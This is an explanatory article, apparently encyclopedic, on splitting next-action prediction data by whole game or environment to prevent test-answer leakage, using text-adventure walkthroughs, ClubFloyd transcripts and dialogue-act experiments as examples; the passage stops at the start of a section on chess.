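# Holding out whole games or environments so that training examples do not reveal test answers

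## What is being predicted, and what does it mean to split the data by game?

In machine learning, holding out whole games or environments means putting every example from one environment in either the training data or the test data, so the test covers only environments that are absent from training. An environment is a world with its own rules, places and vocabulary in which an agent acts, such as a text game, a website, a phone app or a simulated house. Holding out whole environments matters most for models that predict the next action in a sequence, because their examples are short, overlapping excerpts from a longer record. If neighbouring excerpts are split between training and testing, a training excerpt can contain the answer to a test example.

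Text-adventure games are a convenient starting point because the data are small enough to read and because researchers working on these games plainly stated the reason for holding out whole games in 2022.

### The task

A text adventure, or work of interactive fiction, is a computer game without pictures. The player reads a description of a scene, types a short command, and reads what happens. Will Crowther created the first verified example, *Colossal Cave Adventure*, in 1975, and Don Woods released an expanded version in 1977, according to *Affordance Extraction with an External Knowledge Database for Text-Based Simulated Environments* (2022). *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the genre with Adam Cadre's *9:05*. The game opens in a messy bedroom where a telephone is ringing. The player types "answer phone", and the game prints the tirade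 of a caller who wants to know why the player has not left for a nine o'clock presentation.

Each passage that the game prints is an observation, and each command, which the player types freely, is an action. *Zork I*, a fantasy game often used in this research, has a vocabulary of 697 words, which allows more than 200 billion four-word commands. Almost all of them are gibberish or have no effect. Hausknecht and colleagues estimate that perhaps a hundred actions are valid in a typical situation, meaning that the game recognises them and they change the state of its world. Their software, Jericho, connects learning programs to existing games and can list the valid actions at any point. It tries a candidate command, checks whether the game's internal tree of objects has changed, and restores the saved position before trying the next.

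A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions from one playthrough, written $(o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, \ldots, o_l, a_l)$ for a playthrough of $l$ steps. A walkthrough is a trajectory that reaches the maximum score. Jericho includes one for each game it supports. *Modeling Worlds in Text* (Ammanabrolu and Riedl, 2021) points out that a walkthrough gives only one possible solution.

To train a model on such records, researchers cut each trajectory into samples. A sample, or row, pairs a context with the action that came next. Yao, Rao and colleagues (2020), in *Keep CALM and Explore*, settled on a short context that later work has kept. At step $t$ it consists of the previous observation, the previous action and the current observation:

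$$c_t = (o_{t-1},\ a_{t-1},\ o_t), \qquad \text{target: } a_t$$

The first step of a game has no previous step, so Yao and colleagues use a stock observation ("You are at the start of your journey") and action ("begin journey") in its place.

In one part of the *Zork I* walkthrough, the player is in a living room, has just picked up a sword, and moves a large oriental rug. In the sample for the next step, the previous observation is the game's reply "taken", the previous action is "move rug", and the current observation reports that the rug has slid aside to reveal a closed trap door. The target is the command to open the trap door. Yao and colleagues also add a description of the room and the player's inventory to each current observation. Without these, the three-element context would often omit something essential, such as a key the player found fifty steps earlier.

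The target is the gold action, the recorded action that counts as the correct answer for its step. In a walkthrough, the gold action is part of a solution that earns every point, while in a transcript of ordinary play it is only what a player typed. Even in a walkthrough, it may not be the only good move, since a player can often pick up two objects in either order. The same move can also be worded in different ways. In the *Zork I* stretch, the answer key has "push rug" for the step that the next context records as "move rug".

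Towle and Zhou (2023), in *Learn What Is Possible, Then Choose What Is Best*, a paper that first came out at a conference in 2022, turned this into a multiple-choice test. Their model receives the context and the list of valid actions, about 18 per step on average in the games they tested, and ranks them. Their measure is recall@1, the share of test samples for which the model ranks the gold action first. With $n$ test samples and $\hat a_i$ as the model's first choice on sample $i$,

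$$\text{recall@1} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

Predicting actions in this way differs from playing because every context in the test comes from the record, so a wrong answer at one step doesn't affect the next question. In play, a wrong command can lose the lantern or kill the character, and the player has to deal with the result. Models still find full play hard. In the current version of the *TALES* benchmark (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played 54 Jericho games, each scored from 0 to 100. It averaged 24.9 after 100 steps and 66.9 after 500, while walkthroughs reach 58.2 and 95.8 in the same numbers of steps.

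### What a test score estimates

A model with enough capacity can memorise its training examples, so its score on them is weak evidence of how it will do on other data. The standard remedy is to set some data aside for testing. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the division into training and test sets the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

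The data is usually split into three parts. The model learns from the training set, and researchers use the validation set to choose between versions of the model. Yao and colleagues, for instance, built a simple model that predicts each word of a command from the words just before it, and they used validation data to decide how many preceding words it should consider. Such choices gradually fit the model to the validation set as well, so researchers leave the third part, the test set, untouched until the end. Similarly, in competitions on the website Kaggle, entrants repeatedly check their progress against one held-out set, which determines a public ranking, and the organisers use a separate set only once, to decide the final order (Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues, 2019).

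The test score estimates the score the model would get on new data of the kind the researchers want to make a claim about. For next-action prediction, the new data could be an unseen step from a playthrough the model was partly trained on, a new playthrough of a game it was trained on, or a game it was not trained on. Recall@1 has the same formula in all three cases but estimates a different quantity in each.

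*Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012) defines leakage as the introduction of information about the target that "should not be legitimately available" to the model. For a model that predicts actions, this means information that it gets in training or in its prompt but would not have in the use that the test is meant to represent. Leakage usually makes the score too high.

The word "legitimately" means that what counts as leakage depends on the purpose. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) count dependence between training and test samples as leakage unless the scientific claim concerns data with the same dependence. One of their examples is a study that set out to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images. Images of the same patients were in both the training and test sets, so the study's score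 was for patients whose images the model had been trained on.

The same reasoning applies to games. Hausknecht and colleagues trained two of their agents separately on each game and then scored them on that game. This is a fair test of whether an agent can learn *Zork I*, but they wrote that it "falls short of demonstrating truly general IF game playing" (IF means interactive fiction) and proposed evaluating future agents on games outside their training set.

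### Rows, trajectories and games

Ways of splitting a dataset differ in which samples they keep together. A row-level split assigns each sample to training or test at random. This is the default in much of machine learning, and it works well when samples are independent of one another. A trajectory-level split puts all the samples from a trajectory in either training or test. An environment-level split does the same for all the samples from an environment, which for text games means splitting by game.

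The table shows how each scheme splits the same twelve samples. They come from two games, each played twice, with three steps per playthrough. Every scheme puts six samples in the test set.

| Playing (steps 1, 2, 3) | Row-level split | Trajectory-level split | Environment-level split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game A, first playing | train, **test**, train | train, train, train | train, train, train |
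| Game A, second playing | **test**, train, **test** | **test, test, test** | train, train, train |
| Game B, first playing | train, **test**, **test** | train, train, train | **test, test, test** |
| Game B, second playing | **test**, train, train | **test, test, test** | **test, test, test** |

In the row-level column, each of the four playings has steps in both the training and test sets, so the model trains on the immediate neighbours of its test samples. The trajectory-level split prevents this by keeping each playing whole, but the training set still contains one playing of each game. That playing has the same rooms and objects as the test playing and, since both players faced the same puzzles, probably many of the same commands. Under the environment-level split, the model trains on nothing from game B, which makes the test harder but here also makes the whole result depend on one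 game.

### Two sources of data

Most of the text-game work on next-action prediction draws on two collections, one large and messy, the other small and clean.

The large dataset comes from ClubFloyd, a group that has met online since September 2007 to play interactive fiction. The players talk in a chat room and pass commands to a program named Floyd, which runs the game and prints its replies. Yao and colleagues collected 426 transcripts covering 590 games. They removed the players' conversation and commands such as "save" and "restore", corrected typing errors, expanded abbreviations ("x" became "examine"), and dropped commands the game did not recognize. This left 223,527 pairs of context and action. Towle and Zhou report 210,626 pairs for the version they used. Both groups removed transcripts of the games they later used to test their models.

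ClubFloyd's members know the genre well but often not the particular game, so they wander, try things that fail and return to earlier saved positions. In the transcripts where Towle and Zhou could follow the score, players took an average of 18.2 steps per reward, compared with 9.7 in the walkthroughs. A model trained on the collection therefore learns what people tend to type in a given situation, which is only loosely related to what wins.

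A ClubFloyd transcript also doesn't exactly match any of the three units. IFWiki's *ClubFloyd* entry logs meetings at which the group got through several short games, and long games that took more than one meeting. *Fish!* took two sessions in June 2011, and *Heist* took five the following spring. Splitting such data by transcript keeps each session in one piece, but it can put the first half of a game in the training set and the second half in the test set.

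The small collection consists of Jericho's walkthroughs. Towle and Zhou used 28 of them, one per game, and got 6,149 samples. That is roughly one sample per step, since the solution lengths that Hausknecht and colleagues list for the 28 games in Yao and colleagues' experiments add up to 6,221. The average is about 220 steps per game, although Yao and colleagues' own table gives 98, which does not fit the totals. The games differ greatly in length. The shortest solution, for *Acorn Court*, takes 17 steps, while the longest takes 1,264, about a fifth of the collection.

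This collection has one walkthrough per game, so splitting it by trajectory is the same as splitting it by environment. The only choice is between shuffling the rows and holding out whole games. Like Ammanabrolu and Riedl before them, Towle and Zhou held out whole games. Their stated reason was to prevent test contamination, since the context of one sample also includes the correct action for another.

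## How can one example's context give away another example's answer?

Towle and Zhou hold out whole games because consecutive samples overlap. Almost every action in a playthrough appears twice, first as the answer for its own step and then, one step later, as the previous action in the context. A random split can put the first sample in the test set and the second in the training set, so the model trains on text that contains the answer to a test question.

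### The overlap in *Zork I*

Yao and colleagues print the *Zork I* passage with the rug and the trap door, in which the player then climbs down and lights a lantern. The table shows the four samples with shortened observations.

| Step | Previous observation | Previous action | Current observation | Gold action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | A sword hangs above the trophy case | get sword | The player has the sword; a large rug covers the floor | push rug |
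| 23 | The player has the sword | move rug | The rug slides aside and reveals a closed trap door | open trap |
| 24 | The rug slides aside and reveals a closed trap door | open trapdoor | The trap door opens onto a staircase | **down** |
| 25 | The trap door opens onto a staircase | **down** | The player is in the dark and the trap door has shut | turn on lantern |

Suppose that step 24 lands in the test set and step 25 in the training set:

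$$\text{test: } (o_{23},\ \text{open trapdoor},\ o_{24}) \rightarrow \text{down}$$

$$\text{training: } (o_{24},\ \text{down},\ o_{25}) \rightarrow \text{turn on lantern}$$

The test question ends with the staircase, $o_{24}$, and its answer is the next command. The training sample begins with the same staircase, followed by that command. The same holds at any step $t$, because the next sample's context, $(o_t, a_t, o_{t+1})$, starts with sample $t$'s current observation and answer.

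Like "push rug", "open trap" reappears in different wording, so a search for identical strings would find only one of the three answers that reappear in this stretch. The answer key uses the same wording as Jericho's list of valid actions, which is probably its source. The copy of the observations in the next sample also leaves out the added room description and inventory.

In the ClubFloyd transcripts, the command that answers one sample can appear word for word in the context of the next. This happens with both commands in a passage of *9:05* that Yao and colleagues reproduce, where a player sitting in a car tries "put car in reverse" and then "drive".

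Deleting past actions from the contexts would not reliably remove the leak, since two neighbouring observations often reveal what happened between them. Microsoft researchers working on text-game agents give the example of a player who stands at the foot of a tall tree in one observation and sits on a large branch in the next, so the action in between was probably "climb tree". They trained the agent to make this kind of inference by having it pick the action that links two observations. In *Zork I*, the game's reply to "move rug" also gives away the action, because it describes the rug moving.

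### How often a random split exposes an answer

A test answer is exposed if it appears in material the model can learn from, whether or not the model uses it. Under a row-level split, the rate of exposure depends on the share $p$ of samples that go to training and the number $k$ of past actions in each context.

The action $a_t$ appears in the contexts of the next $k$ samples. It stays out of the training contexts only if all $k$ of those samples land elsewhere. If the split places each sample independently, that happens with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

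$$P(\text{exposed}) = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Including more past actions in each context exposes more of the test. With 80% of the samples in training, the exposure rate is 80% with one past action, 96% with two, and 99.2% with three.

*The Neighbour's Label* (Amini, Chapariniya and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to a 2019 dialogue study by Tanaka, Takayama and Arase, who cut 1,155 conversations into overlapping windows of five utterances, shuffled the windows, and put 80% in training. Their model predicted the next dialogue act, a category such as a question or an answer, and received the correct acts of the five earlier utterances as input. With $k = 5$, the exposure rate is $1 - 0.2^5$, or 99.97%. Amini and colleagues could not rerun the system, so it is unknown whether, or by how much, this affected its score.

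The formula does not account for the last action in a playthrough, which has no later sample to appear in. This matters little when playthroughs are long, and only 28 of the walkthrough samples are last steps. Towle and Zhou put 4,523 samples in the training set and 1,626 in the test set. If they had shuffled the rows in those proportions instead of holding out games, about 1,190 of the 1,626 test answers would have appeared in training contexts, some in different wording.

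Some models receive the whole history of a playthrough at every step. The action at step $t$ of a playthrough with $l$ steps then appears in all $l - t$ later samples. Averaged over the playthrough, the exposure rate is

$$1 - \frac{1-(1-p)^l}{l\,p}.$$

For a playthrough of 220 steps, about the average in the walkthrough collection, the average exposure rate is 99.4% when 80% of samples are in training. Early answers also appear many times, and about 160 training samples would contain the action from step 20. Shrinking the training set hardly helps, because a single late sample contains nearly every earlier answer. With only 10% of samples in training, the rate is still 95.5%, compared with 10% for a context that holds one past action.

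### Four routes from training data to a better guess

Training on part of a game can affect the score on the rest of it in four ways, one of which is through the next sample's context.

With this kind of leak, the answer for step 24 appears only in samples from step 25 onwards. A player deciding what to do at step 24 could never have those samples in real use. Amini and colleagues therefore count later windows from a test dialogue as leakage, whether the claim is about new dialogues or about predictions during an ongoing one.

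If the previous sample is in training, its context overlaps with the test context, and a model that treats the two as similar may repeat the earlier action. That action is correct when the player does the same thing twice, such as walking north through two rooms, and wrong otherwise. It is always wrong in the *Zork I* stretch, where no two consecutive gold actions are the same. In the three dialogue collections that Amini and colleagues studied, the act repeats in 10% to 23% of cases. They found that exposure to the previous sample can raise scores when the act repeats and lower them when it changes.

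In a text game, the test context already contains the previous sample's answer, because that answer is the action the agent has just taken. Training on the previous sample adds only a learned association between that kind of situation and that command. Dialogue acts are different because people usually label them afterwards, so a system in use might not know the correct label for the previous utterance. Amini and colleagues accept earlier acts as input during an ongoing dialogue only if the system would have observed them.

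Third, the same state may occur elsewhere in the data. When a player returns to a room, restores a saved position, or restarts the game, the same situation leads to the same command. The training set then contains the test question with its answer as the target. Amini and colleagues point to a similar problem in business-process data, where most test sequences duplicate training sequences under the usual splits.

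Two samples can also look alike but have different answers. In the *9:05* stretch, the game twice replies that an object is "either not here or not important". The player's next command is "south" the first time and "drive" the second. A model that memorised the first reply and command would get the second command wrong if it repeated "south".

Finally, the model can learn about the game as a whole. It could learn from other *Zork I* samples that the player carries a brass lantern and that going west from behind the house leads through an open window into the kitchen. Towle and Zhou note that some games have their own words, such as the names of spells, which a model is unlikely to know without training on the game. This knowledge helps with many test steps, but it doesn't pair any particular test question with its answer, so the model still has to choose an action.

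Knowledge of the vocabulary and map is therefore not answer leakage. A person who has played *Zork I* before has the same advantage, and so would a model trained on *Zork I* in order to play it again. The knowledge is a problem only if the score is meant to measure performance on games the model has not trained on. The score would then be too high even if every individual answer stayed hidden, and removing the neighbouring samples would not correct it.

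### What a model can do with an exposed answer

Exposure to an answer may not raise the score, because the answer may be in a part of the sample that the model is never trained to produce. Which parts the model is trained to produce depends on the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

Yao and colleagues' model, CALM, is a version of the language model GPT-2 that they trained to predict only the gold action. For the sample after step $t$, the loss is

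$$-\log p(a_{t+1} \mid o_t,\ a_t,\ o_{t+1}).$$

The exposed answer $a_t$ is an input, to the right of the bar. Training on step 25 teaches the model to output "turn on lantern" when the input contains "down". The loss does not directly train it to output "down" when the input describes the staircase. To benefit on the test, the model would have to learn that link as a side effect.

After three passes through the ClubFloyd data, CALM's first choice matched the player's command in 16% of both training and validation samples. After five passes, it matched in 19% of training samples and 18% of validation samples. This suggests that CALM memorised few specific answers, although the reported losses after three passes, 0.25 on training data and 1.98 on validation data, point to a larger gap than the accuracies do.

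The situation changes if the loss covers every token, meaning every word or piece of a word in the sample. The loss for the same training sample then splits into four terms:

$$-\log p(o_t) - \log p(a_t \mid o_t) - \log p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t) - \log p(a_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t, o_{t+1}).$$

The second term trains the model to predict $a_t$ after $o_t$. This is the test question with a shorter context, so the model now trains directly on the right answer. Under this loss, an exposure rate of 80% means the model has trained on 80% of the test answers as targets.

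A loss restricted to actions can have the same effect if it covers all the actions in a sample, not just the last. Agents often train on records with many turns. In *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization for Vision-Language Agents* (2026), for example, the loss counts target tokens from each turn, except for selected sentences that the researchers mask. The masked text still influences later actions as context, but the model isn't trained to produce it. If researchers cut such records into overlapping samples and shuffled them without masking the earlier actions, a later sample would train the model on the answer to an earlier one. Readers need to know which tokens the loss covered, as well as how the researchers split the data, to judge whether such a leak matters.

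These differences between losses follow from the formulas, but the closest experiments concern names and private details in ordinary text, not actions in split game records.

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, trained a small language model on facts about invented authors. In one version, the authors' names stayed in the text but did not count towards the loss. The model then used a name in 4.1% of its answers, against 34.3% when the names counted. It still learned facts about the authors, answering 20.8% of questions fully correctly, up from 3.5% before training. So text outside the loss can shape what a model learns without making the model likely to repeat that text. Because the test questions contained the names and the model had learned to write "she" or "he" instead, the experiment shows more about what the model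 tends to say than about what it could recall.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested recall more directly. They trained models on documents with personal names in the input but not in the target output, then gave the models the text just before a name to see whether they would complete it. On hospital discharge summaries, a small model produced one correct name before training and an average of 0.8 after, over five training runs. When the model was also given the name's first letter, correct completions rose from 25 before training to an average of 45.6 after, but the number of different names barely changed, from 15 to an average of 14. Results for other models and kinds of documents were mixed. Input-only text can leave a trace in a model, but in this test the trace was weak and hard to bring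 out. The result applies to CALM's loss only to the extent that the training loss in this study left out the input text.

The amount of training and the kind of answer probably matter too. Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *TRAP* that models memorise more when the training set is small and when training continues after validation loss reaches its minimum. In one experiment, the model had to predict a number that followed from an applicant's other details by a hidden rule. It learned the rule and memorised almost nothing when the rule was easy, but linked each number to the applicant's name when the rule was too hard. By analogy, a model has little need to memorise "turn on lantern", which makes sense in any dark place, but it might memorise the name of a spell. The walkthrough collection should also be at greater risk of memorisation than ClubFloyd, because it has a few thousand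 samples and ClubFloyd has about 200,000.

Towle and Zhou's model, a retrieval-style encoder, uses the training samples differently. It turns the context into one list of numbers, $h_c$, and each candidate action into another, $h_x$, and scores the action by the dot product $h_c \cdot h_x$, which is larger when the two lists point in similar directions. Training raises the score of the gold action relative to the other candidates. As with CALM, the loss for step 25 rewards "turn on lantern", while "down" is only part of the input. Because the contexts for steps 24 and 25 share the staircase text, the encoder may even give them similar lists and favour "turn on lantern" at step 24, one step too early. This has not been tested.

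A nearest-neighbour method is more exposed to the wrong answers around a test step. It stores the training samples, finds those most similar to the test context, and returns their gold actions. For step 24, the most similar samples are likely to be steps 23 and 25, whose gold actions are "open trap" and "turn on lantern". The context of step 25 contains the right answer, but the method returns only that step's gold action.

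A program written to exploit the leak would do much better. It could search the training contexts for the test sample's current observation and return the action that follows it. With one past action in each context and 80% of samples in training, it could find about 80% of the test answers without learning anything about games, provided it could match slightly different versions of the same text. A language model might do something similar if its prompt included retrieved training samples, since "down" would then appear in the prompt right after the staircase.

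In their retrieval experiment, Amini and colleagues added only earlier samples from the test dialogue to the pool of examples, and the samples' contexts contained what people said but not the act labels. They therefore measured only the effect of the previous sample's label. They didn't test how much a score gains when the next sample's context contains the answer, and that remains an open question.

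### What a trajectory-level split removes

Under a trajectory-level split, no training context, however long, can contain the test answer as a past action from the same playthrough. The previous sample's answer is also excluded from the training set. Towle and Zhou could therefore split the ClubFloyd data by transcript and cite the same concern about answers in contexts.

Repeated states are another matter when a game has several playthroughs. Suppose that $m$ other playthroughs contain the same context and the same gold action as a test sample. If each playthrough goes to training independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least one of them does is

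$$1-(1-p)^m.$$

With 80% of playthroughs in training, a single matching playthrough gives an exposure rate of 80%, and three give 99.2%. The formula is the same as for neighbouring samples, but here the answer is the target of a training sample with the same context. CALM, the encoder and a nearest-neighbour method could all learn from that sample directly. So when a claim is about new games, a trajectory-level split can still let a model get test answers in the easiest way, by reusing the targets of matching training samples.

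| Route | Row-level split | Trajectory-level split | Environment-level split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in the next sample's context | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Previous sample's answer as a guess | Open | Closed | Closed |
| Same state elsewhere in the data | Open | Open if the game has other playthroughs | Closed, except where games share text or puzzles |
| Knowledge of the game's vocabulary and map | Open | Open if the game has other playthroughs | Closed, except for what games have in common |

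The last two columns are the same for the walkthroughs but differ for ClubFloyd, where a later session of a game can include rooms and objects from an earlier one.

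## What happens to scores when neighbouring steps fall on both sides of the split?

Splitting neighbouring steps between the training and test sets can raise a model's score, lower it or leave it almost unchanged. The most detailed evidence comes from dialogue, where Amini and colleagues leaked labels on purpose and measured the effect. The leak helped their main model on some test samples and hurt it on others, so splitting by row raised the overall score in one collection of dialogues and lowered it in two. A chess study found little difference between splitting by row and splitting by match. In Go, AlphaGo's developers found that one of their networks had memorised who won each match.

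### Leaking labels on purpose

The models in the dialogue study predict the next dialogue act from the five utterances before it. The researchers used three public collections. In SGD, a system helps a user with a task, and the model predicts the system's acts. In STAR, a person plays the system and has 161 possible actions. AMI consists of recorded meetings, with 15 types of act. The official splits of all three keep each dialogue or meeting whole, so any leak in the experiments was one the researchers introduced.

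The effect of a leaked neighbour should depend on whether the act repeats, so the researchers split the test samples into continuations, which have the same act as the previous labelled sample in the dialogue, and transitions, which have a different one, and analysed them separately.

A row-level split puts most of the test dialogue into training, including its topic and turns of phrase, so comparing it with a dialogue-level split would not isolate this effect. The researchers therefore divided the samples from the test dialogues into four random groups and trained two models for each group. The clean model trained only on other dialogues. For the leaked model, they replaced some of that training data with samples from the other three groups, which came from the same dialogues as the test samples. They matched the replacements by label, so both training sets were the same size and had nearly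 the same mix of acts.

Both models then predicted the same test samples. The researchers repeated the procedure five times with new random groups, so many test samples had their predecessor in training in some repeats but not in others. This let them compare each sample with itself, using the regression

$$D_{tr} = \alpha_t + \beta L_{tr} + \delta L'_{tr} + \gamma N_{tr} + \varepsilon_{tr}.$$

Here $D_{tr}$ is the leaked model's score minus the clean model's score on test sample $t$ in repeat $r$. $L_{tr}$ is 1 if the previous sample is in the leaked training set and 0 otherwise, $L'_{tr}$ is the same for the following sample, and $N_{tr}$ is the number of other samples from that dialogue. The constant $\alpha_t$ accounts for effects specific to the test sample, and $\varepsilon_{tr}$ is random error. The quantity of interest is $\beta$, the effect of having the previous sample in training.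 The researchers estimated it separately for continuations and transitions.

A positive $\beta$ on continuations could still have several causes. Any sample from the same dialogue might help, so they also measured the effect of a placebo row, an earlier sample from the dialogue that is far enough back to share no text with the test context. They also compared purging, which removes the samples next to a test sample from the training set, with removing the same number of other samples from the dialogue. Finally, they shuffled the labels of the leaked samples within each dialogue, which keeps all the leaked text in training but breaks the link between each context and its label.

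### The effect of the previous sample

The main model was a logistic regression on the words and word pairs in the context, with more weight on rare ones. In the table of its results, the middle rows show the effect of the previous sample alone, and the last three compare an ordinary row-level split with one that keeps dialogues or meetings whole.

| | SGD (ranking score) | STAR (nats) | AMI (nats) |
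|---|---|---|---|
| Share of acts that repeat | 13.5% | 9.9% | 23.2% |
| Previous sample in training, act repeats | +0.0285 | +0.129 | +0.221 |
| Previous sample in training, act changes | −0.0129 | −0.049 | −0.072 |
| Row-level split, act repeats | +0.0175 | +0.141 | +0.226 |
| Row-level split, act changes | −0.0148 | −0.051 | −0.015 |
| Row-level split, all samples | −0.0094 | −0.031 | +0.041 |

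The SGD score is label-ranking average precision, which reaches its maximum of 1 when the model ranks the correct acts above all others. The STAR and AMI score is the natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct act, measured in nats. On AMI, a gain of 0.221 nats means that this probability rises by about 25%, and a loss of 0.072 nats means that it falls by about 7%. The SGD figures can't be compared with those for STAR and AMI because they use a different scale.

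In all three collections, the previous sample helped when the act repeated and hurt when it changed. The placebo row had no detectable effect on continuations, so being from the same dialogue was not enough to produce the gain. Removing the two neighbours eliminated 93% of the gain on continuations in SGD and 84% in the other two collections, while removing other samples changed it by at most 2%.

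Shuffling the labels eliminated the gain on SGD and AMI. About a quarter of the gain remained on STAR, where the person playing the system often used stock replies, so a shuffled label was often correct by chance. These results suggest that the classifier learned to link the neighbour's text to the neighbour's label. Much of that text appears again in the test question, because full-length contexts of successive samples share three of their five utterances in SGD and four in AMI.

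Amini and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a neural language encoder, but found no detectable effect of the previous sample in any collection. On SGD, the estimate for continuations was +0.0049, with a 95% interval from −0.0079 to +0.0172. This doesn't rule out an effect, especially as RoBERTa's SGD score was already close to the maximum. On AMI, its score on continuations improved slightly, by 0.045 nats, when training included samples from the test meeting, but the gain did not depend detectably on the neighbouring sample.

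The effect was large for a nearest-neighbour method that used the ten most similar training samples. On SGD, the previous sample raised the method's score by 0.20 when the act repeated and lowered it by 0.08 when the act changed. A row-level split reduced its overall SGD score by 0.09, because most acts change. This fits the expectation that such a method would do badly in *Zork I*.

Including the following sample in training slightly lowered the transition scores on SGD and STAR and had no clear effect on AMI, although the researchers had also expected it to help on transitions. Its context includes the utterance whose act the model has to predict, but not the label of that act. Its label is the next act, which is the right answer for only 7% to 20% of transitions.

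In the dialogue experiments, the leaked label mainly belongs to the preceding item and is not the test answer itself, so the results do not estimate how much a row-level split would inflate recall@1 on text-game walkthroughs.

### How a leak can leave the average flat or lower it

If a share $\pi_C$ of the test samples are continuations, and the leak changes the score by $\Delta_C$ on continuations and $\Delta_T$ on transitions, the change in the average score is

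$$\Delta = \pi_C\,\Delta_C + (1-\pi_C)\,\Delta_T.$$

On AMI, the effect of the previous sample alone almost cancels out:

$$0.232 \times 0.221 + 0.768 \times (-0.072) = 0.051 - 0.055 = -0.004 \text{ nats}.$$

The gain on a continuation is three times the loss on a transition, but transitions are more than three times as common, so someone who looked only at the average would conclude that the leak had no effect.

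With the row-level results for SGD, the average goes down:

$$0.135 \times 0.0175 + 0.865 \times (-0.0148) = 0.0024 - 0.0128 = -0.0104.$$

This is close to the measured change of −0.0094, which also includes the first act of each dialogue, where there is no previous act to copy. The same sum gives −0.032 nats for STAR, where the measured change was −0.031, and +0.041 for AMI, where the measured change was also +0.041.

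The average stays flat when the share of continuations is

$$\pi_C = \frac{-\Delta_T}{\Delta_C - \Delta_T}.$$

For the row-level results, that share is 46% on SGD, 27% on STAR and 6% on AMI. Only AMI has a higher share of continuations than this, so only its average rose. AMI's average also benefited because the loss on transitions was much smaller under the row-level split (−0.015 nats) than from the previous sample alone (−0.072 nats). A row-level split also puts other parts of the meeting into training, which may have helped on transitions.

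A change in the average score cannot show whether a split is clean. A researcher whose score rises after moving from a row-level to a dialogue-level split might conclude that there had been no leak, when the leak had pushed the model towards wrong answers on most test samples. A published score lower than others isn't evidence of a stricter split either. Amini and colleagues recommend reporting the scores for continuations and transitions alongside the average.

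### Labels that leak through the prompt

Even if the training data doesn't reveal test answers, labelled examples in the model's prompt still can. Developers often choose these examples by searching a pool for the samples most similar to the test question. If the pool includes the test dialogue, the closest match is likely to be the sample just before the test sample.

The second experiment tested this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, two language models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each prompt contained four retrieved examples with their acts. The clean pool left out the test dialogue, and for AMI it left out every meeting in the same series, since these had the same participants. The exposed pool added the earlier samples from the test dialogue. Each model answered two sets of 750 questions from SGD and two from AMI. A smaller, exploratory test on STAR used only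 Qwen.

When the search compared words, the previous sample was among the four examples for 97.6% of questions in the first SGD set and 99.3% in the first AMI set. When the search used a neural network to compare texts, those figures fell to 43.2% and 83.9%. The amount of leakage therefore depends on the search method as well as the pool. The researchers did not run the language models with the second method's examples.

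On AMI, when the act repeated, the exposed pool raised the log probability of the correct act by 2.58 nats for Qwen and 2.40 for Mistral, more than a tenfold increase in probability. When the act changed, the log probability fell by 0.55 and 0.86 nats, respectively. On SGD, Qwen gained 0.46 nats when the act repeated and lost 0.63 when it changed, while Mistral gained 0.55 and lost 0.76. These figures pool the two sets of questions. Qwen's SGD results are less certain than the others because its gain was not clearly different from zero in the first set, and neither was its loss in the second.

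Overall accuracy, weighted by how often acts actually repeat, changed little. On AMI, it rose by 3.6 percentage points for Qwen and 2.0 for Mistral. On SGD, it fell by 3.8 points for Mistral and 1.1 for Qwen, though the Qwen drop was too small to distinguish from zero.

Some of the benefit came from the earlier sample's text rather than its label. In a follow-up on AMI continuations, adding the previous sample with its label raised Qwen's score by 3.5 nats, while adding it without the label raised the score by 1.5 nats. Only the 2.0 nats from the label are answer leakage, because a system that joins a dialogue partway through would ordinarily have what people said earlier as context.

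These two models were poor at the AMI task, which may have made them more likely to copy. With examples in the prompt, they were right between 9% and 16% of the time, while repeating the previous act would have been right 23% of the time. A stronger model might rely less on a copied label, so the sizes of these effects may differ in current systems.

Leaving the test dialogue out of the pool did not lower Qwen's accuracy much on SGD. Accuracy in the two sets was 51.6% and 51.5% with the clean pool, compared with 48.9% and 51.9% with the exposed one. Without any examples it was 26.1% and 28.9%, so examples from other dialogues gave the model most of the benefit of retrieval.

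### Checking a system without retraining it

It is often unclear how a dialogue study divided its data. Amini and colleagues reviewed 78 studies from 2019 to 2026 that predict from a window of earlier utterances. Of these, 46 kept dialogues whole or used an official grouped split, 4 split by row, and 6 used a mix of methods. In the other 22, the method was unclear.

For systems that did split by row, the researchers propose a check that requires only the split and the model's test scores. It groups the test samples by whether their previous sample went to training, then compares the two groups' scores, separately for continuations and transitions. On continuations, the difference was +0.0316 on SGD (+0.0285 in the randomised experiment), +0.090 nats on STAR (+0.129 in the experiment) and +0.225 nats on AMI (+0.221 in the experiment). The check also found a loss on transitions in all three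 collections. It is less reliable than the experiment because it compares different test samples, whereas the experiment compares each sample with itself.

The same idea would work for a text game with a row-level split. Comparing scores on test steps whose next sample went to training with scores on the other test steps would show whether the model scores higher when a training context contains the answer, the leak that worried Towle and Zhou.

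Their other check, for systems that retrieve examples, counts how often the model predicts the previous act on transitions, where that answer is always wrong. On the first AMI set, the exposed pool raised this rate from 10.2% to 33.6% for Qwen and from 12.4% to 35.3% for Mistral. Some models repeat acts even without a leak, so the rate is informative only when compared with a reference, such as a run with the clean pool or with no examples.

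On SGD, this check would have missed the problem. Nearly every prompt contained the previous sample and its label, yet the rate changed by less than five percentage points and stayed below the rate for prompts with no examples.

Neither check has yet exposed a leak in a published system, because the researchers tried them only on leaks of their own making.

### Chess positions from the same match

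Neighbouring steps in chess and Go overlap in the same way, since one position differs from the next by a single move. Splitting the data by match (one playthrough of the game) is a trajectory-level split. It tests the model on new matches of a game it has trained on.

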